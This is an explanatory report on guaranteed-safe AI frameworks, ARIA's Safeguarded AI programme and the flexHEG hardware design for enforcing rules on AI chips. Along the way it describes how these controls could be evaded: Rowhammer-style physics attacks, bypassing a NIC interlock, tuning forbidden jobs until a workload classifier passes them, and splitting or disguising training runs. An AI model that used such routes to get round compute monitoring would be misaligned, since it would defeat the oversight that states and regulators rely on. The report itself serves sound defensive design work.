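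The 2023 proposal ranks high on the first and last of these scales, since it calls for world models that follow from the laws of physics (level 4) and for machine-checked proofs (level 9). Level 9 covers any sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including zero.

The lower half of the verifier scale is ordinary testing. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier searches the possible inputs and has a formula for how much it has not yet covered. This is weaker than a proof. Their formal definition is looser still, because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer keeps running but may still be far off when someone must decide whether to deploy the system.

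A high grade for one part cannot make up for a low grade in another. At level 1, for example, the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, so even a perfect proof about how an AI behaves in it limits the risk only inside the simulator.

As in the 2023 scheme, specifications get harder to write as the task becomes more open-ended, and harm is hard to define. An appendix offers a starting point, drawing on earlier work by the co-author Joseph Halpern. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default for that situation and a different event would have led to a better one. For example, a treatment harms a patient if it leaves them at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the default is 0.6 and another treatment would have led to 0.7. Somebody still has to supply the scale, the default and a causal model of the patient. Applying the definition in a complex world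 model is, in the paper's words, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### What the worked examples establish

The paper sketches eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, and lists the parts each would need. For code translation, the world model consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, both of which programmers know how to write. Medical diagnosis would need a model of the human body that captures the complexities of its physiology and diseases, and nobody has such a model.

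In this framework, a limit on harm follows if the world model is accurate, the specification is adequate and the verifier is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues do not show that anyone can build these three parts. They describe all three as difficult problems and present their work as a research agenda.

### Little about chips

Dalrymple and colleagues say little about hardware in the framework paper, and they do not repeat the 2023 proposal that GPUs run only programs that come with a proof. They call their approach "agnostic" about how the developer made the AI and how it is contained. They describe a gate that the AI's output must pass through, but the program producing that output can already be running on any chip.

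In the paper, hardware matters partly as a foundation, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they run on. The paper therefore adopts the 2023 paper's idea of starting with simple components, such as sensors and memory devices, that come with physics-based proofs and reveal any tampering. It also lists the 2023 paper's location limits and expiry dates for AI hardware, and a remote kill switch, among the easier early projects, which would be useful even if the more ambitious plans failed.

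The passage closest to certified computation is a short example in which an AI system allocates a data centre's processors to customers. Its specification includes legal limits on computing and the exclusion of "unauthorised applications". The example does not explain what makes an application authorised, so a signature or a licence might be enough. The guarantee covers only the system that allocates the processors, not the customers' programs.

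The paper gives more detail on deployment infrastructure, the equipment and software around a running AI. A monitor would compare what happens with what the world model predicts. If the two differ, the infrastructure would disable the AI and hand control to a trustworthy backup. The backup is needed because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. Permission to operate can also expire after a set time, which keeps n small in the drone example. The system then has to pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

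The guarantee now applies to the behaviour of a deployed system instead of the program that a chip executes. One advantage is that the AI can remain an unreadable neural network, although the 2023 paper mostly wanted to keep such networks out of deployed systems. The drawback is that the design does not force an operator to use the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them, but they mostly leave the politics to others. They hope certificates will help rivals cooperate, as verification helped with nuclear treaties. However, a certificate does not show that the system it describes is the one running in the data centre. To check this, a rival needs attestation or an inspector.

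### Fourteen projects and a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro go further into hardware, and several of the fourteen projects in their 2024 post concern physical devices. They propose physics-based formal models of the engineering disciplines, so that engineers can prove properties of their designs. They also propose basic components with provable security, such as secure memory and units whose computations others can verify. Small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system, would show that these components work together. The final project includes policy work on hardware that could verify compliance with treaties to run only constrained models. Only this project deals with restricting what chips run, and the post gives no design for the hardware.

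In the comments, Omohundro explained why current methods of chip verification are not enough. Chip makers already use formal methods, but mainly to check that digital circuits compute correctly. The Rowhammer attack exploits the physics of memory chips by accessing some rows of memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A chip that checked only the proof about the eight-cell buffer would not stop this, because a program can carry out the attack without writing outside its own buffer. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use the model to identify all dangerous patterns and translate software into equivalent programs that provably avoid them.

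GPUs also make proofs harder because they round numbers and may add them in a different order on each run. A proof can allow for this by replacing each number with an interval that is certain to contain it, but the intervals can quickly become too wide to be useful. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two x's as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. One commenter warned that in a large language model the ranges would grow until they became meaningless. Omohundro replied that better methods track how the values depend on each other. In any case, the proofs would be about the simpler programs that the network writes, as in the 2023 scheme.

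The proposal for an unpickable mechanical lock led to a bet. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the framework, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the framework's co-authors that the lock proposal would not succeed. For the co-author to win, somebody must formally verify a design and make at least three copies of the lock by the end of 2026, and experts must fail to pick it by the end of 2027. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys.

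Even a lock was hard to specify. Another commenter asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The low estimate reflects how little work was under way and isn't evidence that such a lock is impossible, since nobody had yet tried and failed.

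### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA, the British research agency, set out in 2024 to build the parts that the framework describes. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in funding, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original goal was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described as an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits. Each gatekeeper would serve a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

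The work had three strands. One would create a language for world models and specifications, and a platform for checking certificates. Another, with £18 million for a single non-profit organisation, would develop the machine learning. The third would show that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical setting. This third strand had nine research teams by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

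For an electricity grid, an AI would design a controller, which may be a neural network, and supply a certificate with it. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the certificate as a quickly checkable argument that the controller and the world model together satisfy the specification. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives Lyapunov functions as the classic example. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, with the lowest number for the desired state. If the number provably falls at every step, the system keeps moving towards the desired state, much as a marble in a bowl settles at the bottom. The function does roughly the same job for a physical system as the loop invariant did for the buffer. A neural network can learn a suitable function, and a small, trusted checker can then confirm that it works.

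ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in late 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He said that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway, and that the programme would more likely than not have chosen no team. This improved the prospects for building the verifier, since the AI needed to find proofs was getting better without ARIA's help.

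ARIA also dropped the next round of gatekeeper applications, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. It did so because the plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. Anyone with a copy of such a model can run it without a gatekeeper. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient. A rule built into chips might have made gatekeepers compulsory, but the revised thesis does not propose one.

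Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and models. The toolkit's planned database could still make proof an entry requirement, by rejecting any change that comes without a valid one. Ammann also lists as an open question how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them.

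The applications now begin with cybersecurity, where ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on Android devices. Teams build software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break each system. These attacks can provide evidence that a framework paper cannot, but the projects are still at an early stage, as ARIA issued the call for proposals only in May 2026.

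Ammann lists hardware among the possible applications, such as checking a processor's design against its specification or firmware against a model of the chip. These checks could make a future proof-checking chip more trustworthy, but they would not restrict what any chip runs. ARIA addressed such restrictions separately, in the flexHEG reports it commissioned.

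## The flexHEG chip designed in 2024 and 2025

FlexHEG began as a set of requirements, which Dalrymple explained in the February 2025 talk using three standard terms from information security. Confidentiality means that nobody can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from computing. Dalrymple wants the chip's owner to be sure of confidentiality and integrity, whatever firmware the chip receives later. The owner would not have the same assurance of availability, because a governing authority should be able to forbid certain computations, even if the owner has secret help from a foreign government. The chip should stop working if its owner cuts it open.

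The authority can act only through disclosed rules, so it cannot secretly shut down anyone's work. The chip must also be able to work without sending any data out, for example behind a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. New rules should reach the chips about every ten minutes, so that an authority could respond to an AI emergency. A quorum of parties would approve each rule change, and could also change the quorum itself or permanently exclude certain kinds of future rule.

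Dalrymple divides the design into six parts: a physical perimeter with sensors, a way for the chip to disable itself, a processor that applies the rules, a channel for new rules, encrypted links between chips, and a way for the processors to check what a whole cluster is doing. Dalrymple says these problems are "still not all completely solved". The physical argument for the perimeter is that every volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance, so it should be possible to list every way information could leak out and mask each one with noise. But the list would have to be complete, and the cache attack Omohundro described in 2013 worked because the formal model had left out a leak.

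The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* sets two essential conditions for the design. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device, and rule-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. The memo rates the available mechanisms between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale and sets a target of at least 7, which is roughly a prototype that works in real conditions. It expresses hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

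### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor runs the checks. It has to be a general-purpose computer because nobody knows in advance what the rules will be. It also needs its own source of random numbers and protection against known attacks, such as disturbing its voltage. It can still be small. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute about 0.5% of the chip's work and compare the results.

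Rival states would have to trust this processor, and one of them may have built it. The designers therefore want to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture and whose regular structure makes hidden additions easier to spot. A third is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and accept any result that at least two agree on, although each extra supplier is another possible source of sabotage.

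In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues preferred to put the processor on a separate chip, because outsiders could audit it without seeing the secret design of the GPU. But a smuggler could divert GPUs before anyone attached the processor. Pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that neither works without the other, might prevent this. Dalrymple expects future designs to put the processor on the same piece of silicon as the GPU, where it would be harder to remove but also harder for outsiders to inspect.

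### The interlock

A guarantee processor that relies on the GPU's own reports can be fooled if someone has tampered with the GPU. The interlock addresses this by sitting on the data path, so everything entering or leaving the GPU passes through it. The guarantee processor can then treat the GPU as a black box and block its traffic if a check fails.

The closer the interlock sits to the GPU's core, the more data it has to handle. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour placing the interlock where the data rate is lower, at the network interface controller (NIC), which connects GPUs to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre operators can already swap in NICs from other manufacturers, and Amazon uses its own to keep customers'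 workloads apart.

A NIC-based interlock is the easiest to install, but it is not the complete barrier that the concept calls for. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without going through the NIC. The NIC can read the GPUs' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings as they pass through other components.

### The secure enclosure and its heat

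The enclosure protects the GPU, its memory and the guarantee processor from physical attack. In addition to the conducting mesh, it could have sensors that detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Radio waves inside the enclosure could also reveal a change in its shape, though researchers had tested this only with metal probes.

A physically unclonable function could also protect the enclosure. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure wall, and drilling through the wall changes them, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds. If the key only unlocks the GPU's firmware, one leaked copy of the firmware could also let every captured chip run without the key.

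The enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole data centre. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but one breach exposes more GPUs, and the hardware inside is harder to repair. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure that nobody may open therefore has to contain spare GPUs.

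Heat is the main difference from the small cryptographic devices that secure enclosures already protect. Petrie and colleagues estimated what would happen if an H100 had to shed its 700 watts through a copper wall 2 cm thick. The temperature difference across the wall is the heat per unit of area, times the thickness, divided by the conductivity of copper:

700 W ÷ 0.00082 m² × 0.02 m ÷ 401 W/(m·°C) ≈ 42.6 °C

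With the outside of the wall at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C, which is tolerable. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores the thermal resistance where the chip meets the copper, which would make the chip hotter, and the sideways spread of heat in the copper, which would make it cooler. It also assumes that something keeps the outside at 20 °C. The temperature difference across the wall is proportional to its thickness, so a 2 mm wall would add only about 4 °C.

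Newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and some systems need liquid cooling. A sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. For air cooling, the designers suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe.

### Self-disablement

To enforce promises about future use, a device that detects an intrusion has to destroy the GPU's ability to compute before the attacker can disable the guarantee processor. The designers considered three ways of doing this:

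- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. Thousands or millions of them, spread through the GPU, could disable parts such as its multiplication circuits. The manufacturer has to design them into the chip.
- Capacitors could store charge during normal operation and release it into critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the GPU itself, so it suits existing designs.
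- Nanothermite, a material that reacts with intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it, could physically destroy the circuits. It complicates manufacturing and may be a safety hazard.

Petrie and colleagues did not know whether a focused ion beam, a tool for editing chips at microscopic scale, could quickly repair antifuses. If it could, an attacker with enough of these tools might get many disabled chips working again.

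An attacker might also cut the power. The memo proposes a battery, or a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that a power failure sets it off. Such a chip would need electricity even during shipping. A flat battery would then destroy a working GPU, and so would any false alarm from the sensors. If 100,000 GPUs each had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm per year, the operator would lose about 100 a year.

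In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger self-destruction remotely and use it as a weapon. The guarantee processor can still stop a forbidden job by blocking data or limiting power, without damaging the chip.

### The clock and the encrypted links

Rules that expire need a clock that the owner cannot turn back. The designers put this clock behind the same sensors and on the same battery as the rest of the security system. A cheaper alternative counts the chip's working cycles, but an owner could leave chips idle to save up permitted time.

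Large AI models run on many chips at once, so each guarantee processor must identify the other chips that its own chip exchanges data with. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, the user first declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, either in a local table or by requesting approval from an outside authority. It then generates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each approved recipient and sends it. Only those recipients can then read the chip's data.

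Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so a group of 72 chips needs 72 keys instead of the 2,556 it would need with a separate key for every pair. However, sharing keys this way lets an attacker who breaks into one chip read, and perhaps forge, the data of every chip that sends to it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by counting operations. AES, the standard method, takes about 50 operations per byte, and confirming that the data are authentic adds about 25. They multiply these 75 operations by the volume of traffic and divide by the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second:

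| Traffic encrypted | Gigabytes per second | Share of peak computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3,000 | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |

These results agree with their rounded figures of 3%, 11% and 0.5%. Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory's 3,000 gigabytes, but the correct figure of 128 gives the answer they state. The earlier interim report also gave 3% for NVLink, using 60 operations per byte without the authenticity check. It cited Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude for that number.

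The percentages are only a rough guide to size. The H100 reaches its peak rate using circuits that are specialised for matrix arithmetic and cannot run AES. A real design would use dedicated encryption circuits, and the H100 already has some for PCIe. The largest figure may also be avoidable, since memory inside the enclosure needs less protection than memory outside it.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. If computing power translates directly into cost, encrypting NVLink would exceed the ordinary limit. They suggest a cheaper fallback that authenticates only a random, secret selection of the data. This leaves the rest readable, and an attacker who alters a few messages may go undetected.

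### One update with seven signatories

The flexHEG procedure for approving new firmware is a k-of-n scheme, meaning that signatures from any k of the n authorised parties are enough. For example, if seven states held signing keys and the threshold were five, any five of them could approve an update that lowers the largest permitted training run.

The guarantee processor first computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then checks each signature against this hash and the seven public keys it has stored:

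1. Valid signatures from A, B, C and D bring the count to four.
2. A second signature from D adds nothing, because each party counts once.
3. E has signed an earlier draft with a different hash, so that signature fails.
4. A signature from an eighth state fails because the device has no key for it.
5. The count is still four, and the device rejects the update.
6. F signs the final version, the count reaches five, and the device accepts.

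An update needs approval from five of the seven states, so any three can block it. In general, if k of n states must approve, n − k + 1 can block. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which would be two here, but if two states refuse, the other five can still pass the update. If three of the seven keys are lost, nobody can ever update the chips again. A thief needs five keys to forge an update.

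Last year's firmware still has five valid signatures, so the device also needs rollback protection, a stored version number that stops it from returning to older firmware. To make owners install approved updates, Petrie and Aarne would make chips depend on a licence that expires, for example after three months, and that names the oldest firmware version still allowed. A chip without a valid licence stops working. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months, compared with Dalrymple's ten minutes. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but mean more work for operators, especially at sites with no internet connection.

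Because each version expires, every chip would stop if the states could not agree on the next update. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the current version. With seven states, an extension would need four signatures and a new update five, so at least two states must belong to both groups (5 + 4 − 7 = 2). Two states could therefore openly sign a stricter rule with three others, then secretly join the two that opposed it in extending the old rule for some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed.

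Requiring five signatures for an extension would raise the number of states that must double-deal to three, but it would also let three states shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Other remedies are to make chips report their firmware version, or to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the numbering scheme to further research. They expect major states to insist on a veto in any case, so their basic plan requires every party to sign each new rule.

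### How much a paper design can settle

Calculations like those for heat and encryption can rule out a design. If the copper wall had added 400 °C, for example, there would be no need to build one to reject it. A favourable result shows only that one obstacle is smaller than it might have been. A design study can also show that parts exist and fit together logically, and it can reveal conflicts between goals, such as fast updates and little work for operators. It cannot measure how often sensors raise false alarms in a hot, vibrating server, or how much an attacker would have to spend on each chip.

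In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues graded their design against 18 objectives. They were confident about signed updates and general-purpose checking, which rely on standard technology. They wrote that a solution was "likely" for cooling and for adapting existing enclosures. They did not know how hard it would be for a state to defeat the enclosures, and Petrie and Aarne were more pessimistic by April 2025. The rest of the design depends on the enclosure, because an attacker who gets inside it can attack the clock, the keys and the guarantee processor.

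Another problem, which the memo leaves out, is the security of the factories and transport routes the chips pass through. The 2025 overview calls for monitoring them to the satisfaction of all parties, which would require inspectors as well as engineers.

### Four ways to deploy it

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of getting flexHEG functions into data centres:

| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
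|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The GPU or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Slow, and needs the chip designer's help |
| Retrofit | An added or replaced part, such as the NIC | Works with existing GPUs | Easier to detach or deceive |
| Firmware | Code on processors already in the GPU or server | No new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and is hard to audit |
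| Software | Programs on the computers that manage the GPUs | Quickest for outsiders to build | Can record what ran but cannot stop other software from running |

Petrie and Aarne want a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and may use the same hardware for years afterwards. Integrated hardware is very unlikely to be ready in time. They allow 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in leading AI work, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts.

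If work had started in April 2025, when the study appeared, the changeover would have come between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The first chips could have been ready in 2026 at the earliest, but most computing power would still have been unprotected in 2027. If work starts at the end of 2026, the changeover moves to between 2030 and 2034. The estimate of 1 to 4 years is a rough guess, and old chips would take longer to become obsolete if the growth of computing power slowed.

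Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend a faster first version, with a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock on the NIC and automatic checks. They think an independent project with $10 million to $100 million could develop it. Their estimates for the separate tasks total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results. If the system proved easy to fit to current hardware, it could be deployed in 2 to 4 years, so even this version would arrive in 2027 at the earliest. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the chip designers.

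The faster version also provides less protection, because tamper evidence does not stop a government willing to break the seals openly. It would therefore fail the memo's first condition, that nobody can bypass the check without destroying the device.

### The small part played by proof

None of these designs requires a proof before a job may run. The memo does not mention formal verification. The interim report mentions it in a footnote as something that "may be useful" for finding flaws in the guarantee processor. It also lists it as a way to find flaws, along with hired attackers and rewards for reported bugs. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia seems to have formally verified some security code on its GPUs. They also warn that a state involved in the manufacturing could hide weaknesses in components too complex to verify formally, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can breach.

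Dalrymple gives proof a larger role, but still mainly for the security software. In the talk, Dalrymple calls for verified Nvidia drivers on seL4, an operating-system kernel that already has a machine-checked proof. The guarantee processor would block code not approved under its rules, which is close to the 2023 idea of a GPU that runs only certified programs. But under those rules, approval could depend on a safety test or a licence instead of a proof.

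The hardware could support a stricter rule. A processor that can run general-purpose code could run a proof checker as small as the 300-line one for Metamath, and five of the seven states could use an ordinary update to require a valid proof. The states would still need a specification to put in the rule, and developers would need proofs for the programs they want to run.

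## What a flexHEG chip can check, and what its designers gave up

A chip that does not require a proof needs another way to check what its workload does. This is difficult because a single chip mostly multiplies matrices, whether it is part of a large training run or running a model that answers customers' questions. The two uses differ in how results move between thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne compare four methods of checking: logs for an auditor, automatic scanning, declared compute graphs and restricted programming frameworks.

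### Logs for an auditor

At random moments, the device computes a hash of the chip's memory and stores it securely, while the developer keeps the full snapshots. At an audit, the developer hands over snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that account for the changes between snapshots. The developer cannot substitute a harmless program afterwards, because that program's snapshots would not match the stored hashes.

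This is the easiest method to build and the worst for privacy, since the auditor sees the model, the code and the data. Auditing also takes skilled engineers a lot of time, because a developer may have designed the program to hide what it does. To protect secrets, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs sealed, like an aircraft's black box, unless there is an incident, or opening them to regulators only after a set delay. Either way, a regulator would learn of a violation late.

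### Automatic scanning

Scanning needs no change to the developer's software. The guarantee processor measures power use, clock cycles, memory use, the number of connected chips and the traffic between them. A classifier then uses these measurements to assess whether the workload looks like, for example, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Only the classifier's result has to leave the device, so scanning exposes little private information.

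The main weakness is that the classifier can be wrong. If it flags a lawful job, the developer must either reveal the job to clear it or build a harmless example that sets off the same false alarm. A state that openly breaks the rules can keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier passes it, though these changes may slow the job down.

Petrie and Aarne propose updating the classifier regularly and rerunning it on old logs, so that anyone cheating in secret would also have to evade future versions. They also suggest that a language model on the device could read the logs. But secret cheating is hardest when the cheat doesn't know how the classifier works, and the flexHEG design relies on letting every party inspect the rules.

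### Declared compute graphs

A compute graph lists every operation in a job and the data passed between operations. The developer declares the graph to the guarantee processor, which checks that the graph obeys the rule and that the chip performs the listed operations. The details can stay on the device, so outsiders learn little, but the developer has to describe the job completely.

With a static declaration, the developer submits the whole graph before the job starts. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies 1,000 inputs of 4,000 numbers each by a 4,000 × 4,000 table of weights. Each of the 4 million output numbers takes 4,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer needs about 32 billion operations. A hundred such layers need 3.2 trillion. The guarantee processor can add this up and compare the total with the limit before the chip starts computing.

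Of the four methods, checking a declared graph comes closest to requiring a proof before execution. The rule is precise, the developer supplies the evidence, and a simple check determines whether the job may start. But the graph is only a description and may be false, unlike a proof attached to a program, which applies to the code that will run. The device therefore has to keep monitoring the job after it starts.

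The interlock can confirm the data transfers between chips, and the guarantee processor can recompute a random sample of the results. If it recomputes 1 in 192 results and the developer has falsified 1,000, it has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one (1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰). If the developer has falsified only one, the chance is about 0.5%. The recomputation also relies on genuine readings of the GPU's memory.

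### What a chip cannot know in advance

A static declaration works only if the list of operations is fixed before the job starts, but in many jobs the next step depends on the data. In a sparse mixture of experts, a model made of many smaller networks, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of those networks. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Nobody can list in advance which networks will handle which tokens, so a standard static graph cannot describe the job.

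The declaration could include branches and loops, but it would then be a program and subject to Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Similarly, no general method can determine how many rounds programs will need to train a network until its error falls below 1%, or whether they will ever stop.

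Petrie and Aarne find it unclear how much these limits matter for AI workloads. They probably matter little for rules about size, because the device, like a proof-gated chip, can refuse any program whose compliance it cannot determine. The developer can then add a limit, such as 10,000 training rounds, that lets the device calculate the largest possible number of operations. If every token passes through the same number of equally large networks, the device can calculate the total without knowing which networks each token will use. A maximum number of operations does not help with a rule about what happens to particular data.

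With a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The log then records only operations the chip has performed, so the check does not have to predict branches and Rice's theorem does not apply. But the check happens during the run, for instance each time the developer saves a copy of the model, so the chip may already have done some forbidden work.

Petrie and Aarne recommend dynamic declaration as the focus for ambitious research. They estimate that developing a language to describe workloads, with the tools to check and translate them, would take about 24 person-years. Basic checks, such as counting operations, would take another 4 person-years, and more sophisticated ones, such as detecting reinforcement learning, would take at least 10.

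A full graph also takes up a lot of space. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs 10 kernels (small GPU programs) per second and that each kernel takes 1 kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then add 1 gigabyte to the graph every second, or about 86 terabytes a day. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can store the data. The assumed rate is probably low, since many kernels finish in under a millisecond. No single device could hold the whole graph, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

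### Restricted frameworks

In the last method, developers can reach the hardware only through an approved programming framework. The framework might offer no way to write a loop whose length depends on the data, or it might require developers to enter the model's size before they start. This makes some forbidden jobs impossible to write and others easy to detect. The device needs only the information that developers enter into the framework, and none of it has to go to an outsider.

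Developers have to adapt their work to what the framework allows. For example, a framework that accepted only static declarations would exclude standard mixture-of-experts models. Building a new framework would take a long time. An existing one, such as the PyTorch framework used by Meta and several other AI companies, may contain security holes because its makers did not design it to restrain its users.

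### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work out one check in detail, a count of the operations used to train a model. Regulators use this number as a rough measure of what a model can do. Ordinary bookkeeping is easy to falsify. A company with its own data centre could claim to use 80% of it to serve customers and 20% for training, while using all of it for one training run. It could also present one long run as several unrelated short ones.

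In their scheme, each interlock keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data on its own chip:

1. The operator switches all the chips off for long enough to clear their memories, then switches them on again.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources it does not yet have. If a source is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

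The log lists each source separately because a single running total would count some work twice. In the example that Petrie and Aarne give, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip. The second chip performs 1,000 more and sends its result back:

| Event | Single running total | Log with separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
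| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The true total is 3,000, which is what A's log adds up to. The running total is wrong because B's 3,000 already includes the 2,000 operations that A performed.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes: 16 for the session number and 12 for the count, which can go up to about 8 × 10²⁸. A million sources need about 30 megabytes. For the cluster of 100,000 chips, the log would stay at about 3 megabytes throughout the run, while the full compute graph would pass that size within a hundredth of a second. The log is this small because it records only a count for each source.

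The 30-megabyte log accompanies every message. A network card that carries 100 gigabytes per second needs 0.3 milliseconds to send it, which could be a noticeable delay if the messages are small and frequent. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, which may be true of large transfers. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

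A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long message, so the log at the front of the message could be out of date by the end. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for further operations and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The resulting error does not grow as data pass from chip to chip, because each interlock keeps the highest count for a source instead of adding the counts.

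The log counts all work that could have influenced a result, so it may overstate how much actually did. It can also miss work. If nine chips try to solve a problem and only the successful one passes on its answer, the log leaves out the eight failed attempts. Petrie and Aarne mention this exception for synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that one model writes to train another.

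### Data from outside

The count would be useless if a developer could save a half-trained model, start a new job and load the model as ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect the incoming data, for example by checking the sources of a random sample, and sign a hash to confirm that people produced them. Alternatively, they propose that the device accept only old data. To prove their age, the developer could show that an auditor saw the data's hash months ago, or that the hash appears in the history of a public blockchain.

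A device might stop every run at 10²⁶ operations and accept outside data only once the data are three months old. A developer who wants 10²⁷ operations would then have to split the work into ten runs. Waiting three months before each run would take at least 30 months, the figure Petrie and Aarne give. If the data for the first run are already old enough, the nine remaining waits would take 27 months, plus computing time.

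The delay slows large runs but does not prevent them. A wait of a few seconds might be enough to stop developers from secretly combining simultaneous runs, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Small amounts of data, such as customers' questions, could enter without a delay or an explanation. The device would log how much data entered this way so that a developer could not bring in a large model piece by piece.

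### Receipts

A receipt is a signed record of what data a chip processed and how. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues had already proposed tracing a model's receipts back to its random starting weights and adding up the operations. The version with separate sources shows how to do this without double counting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, also considers private but verifiable reports of how much computing a job used.

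Guarantee processors can combine receipts so that outsiders learn only what they need to know. Suppose three groups of chips contributed 3 × 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 1 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. The guarantee processors add these up to 6 × 10²⁵ and sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders don't learn the exact total or how the developer divided the work.

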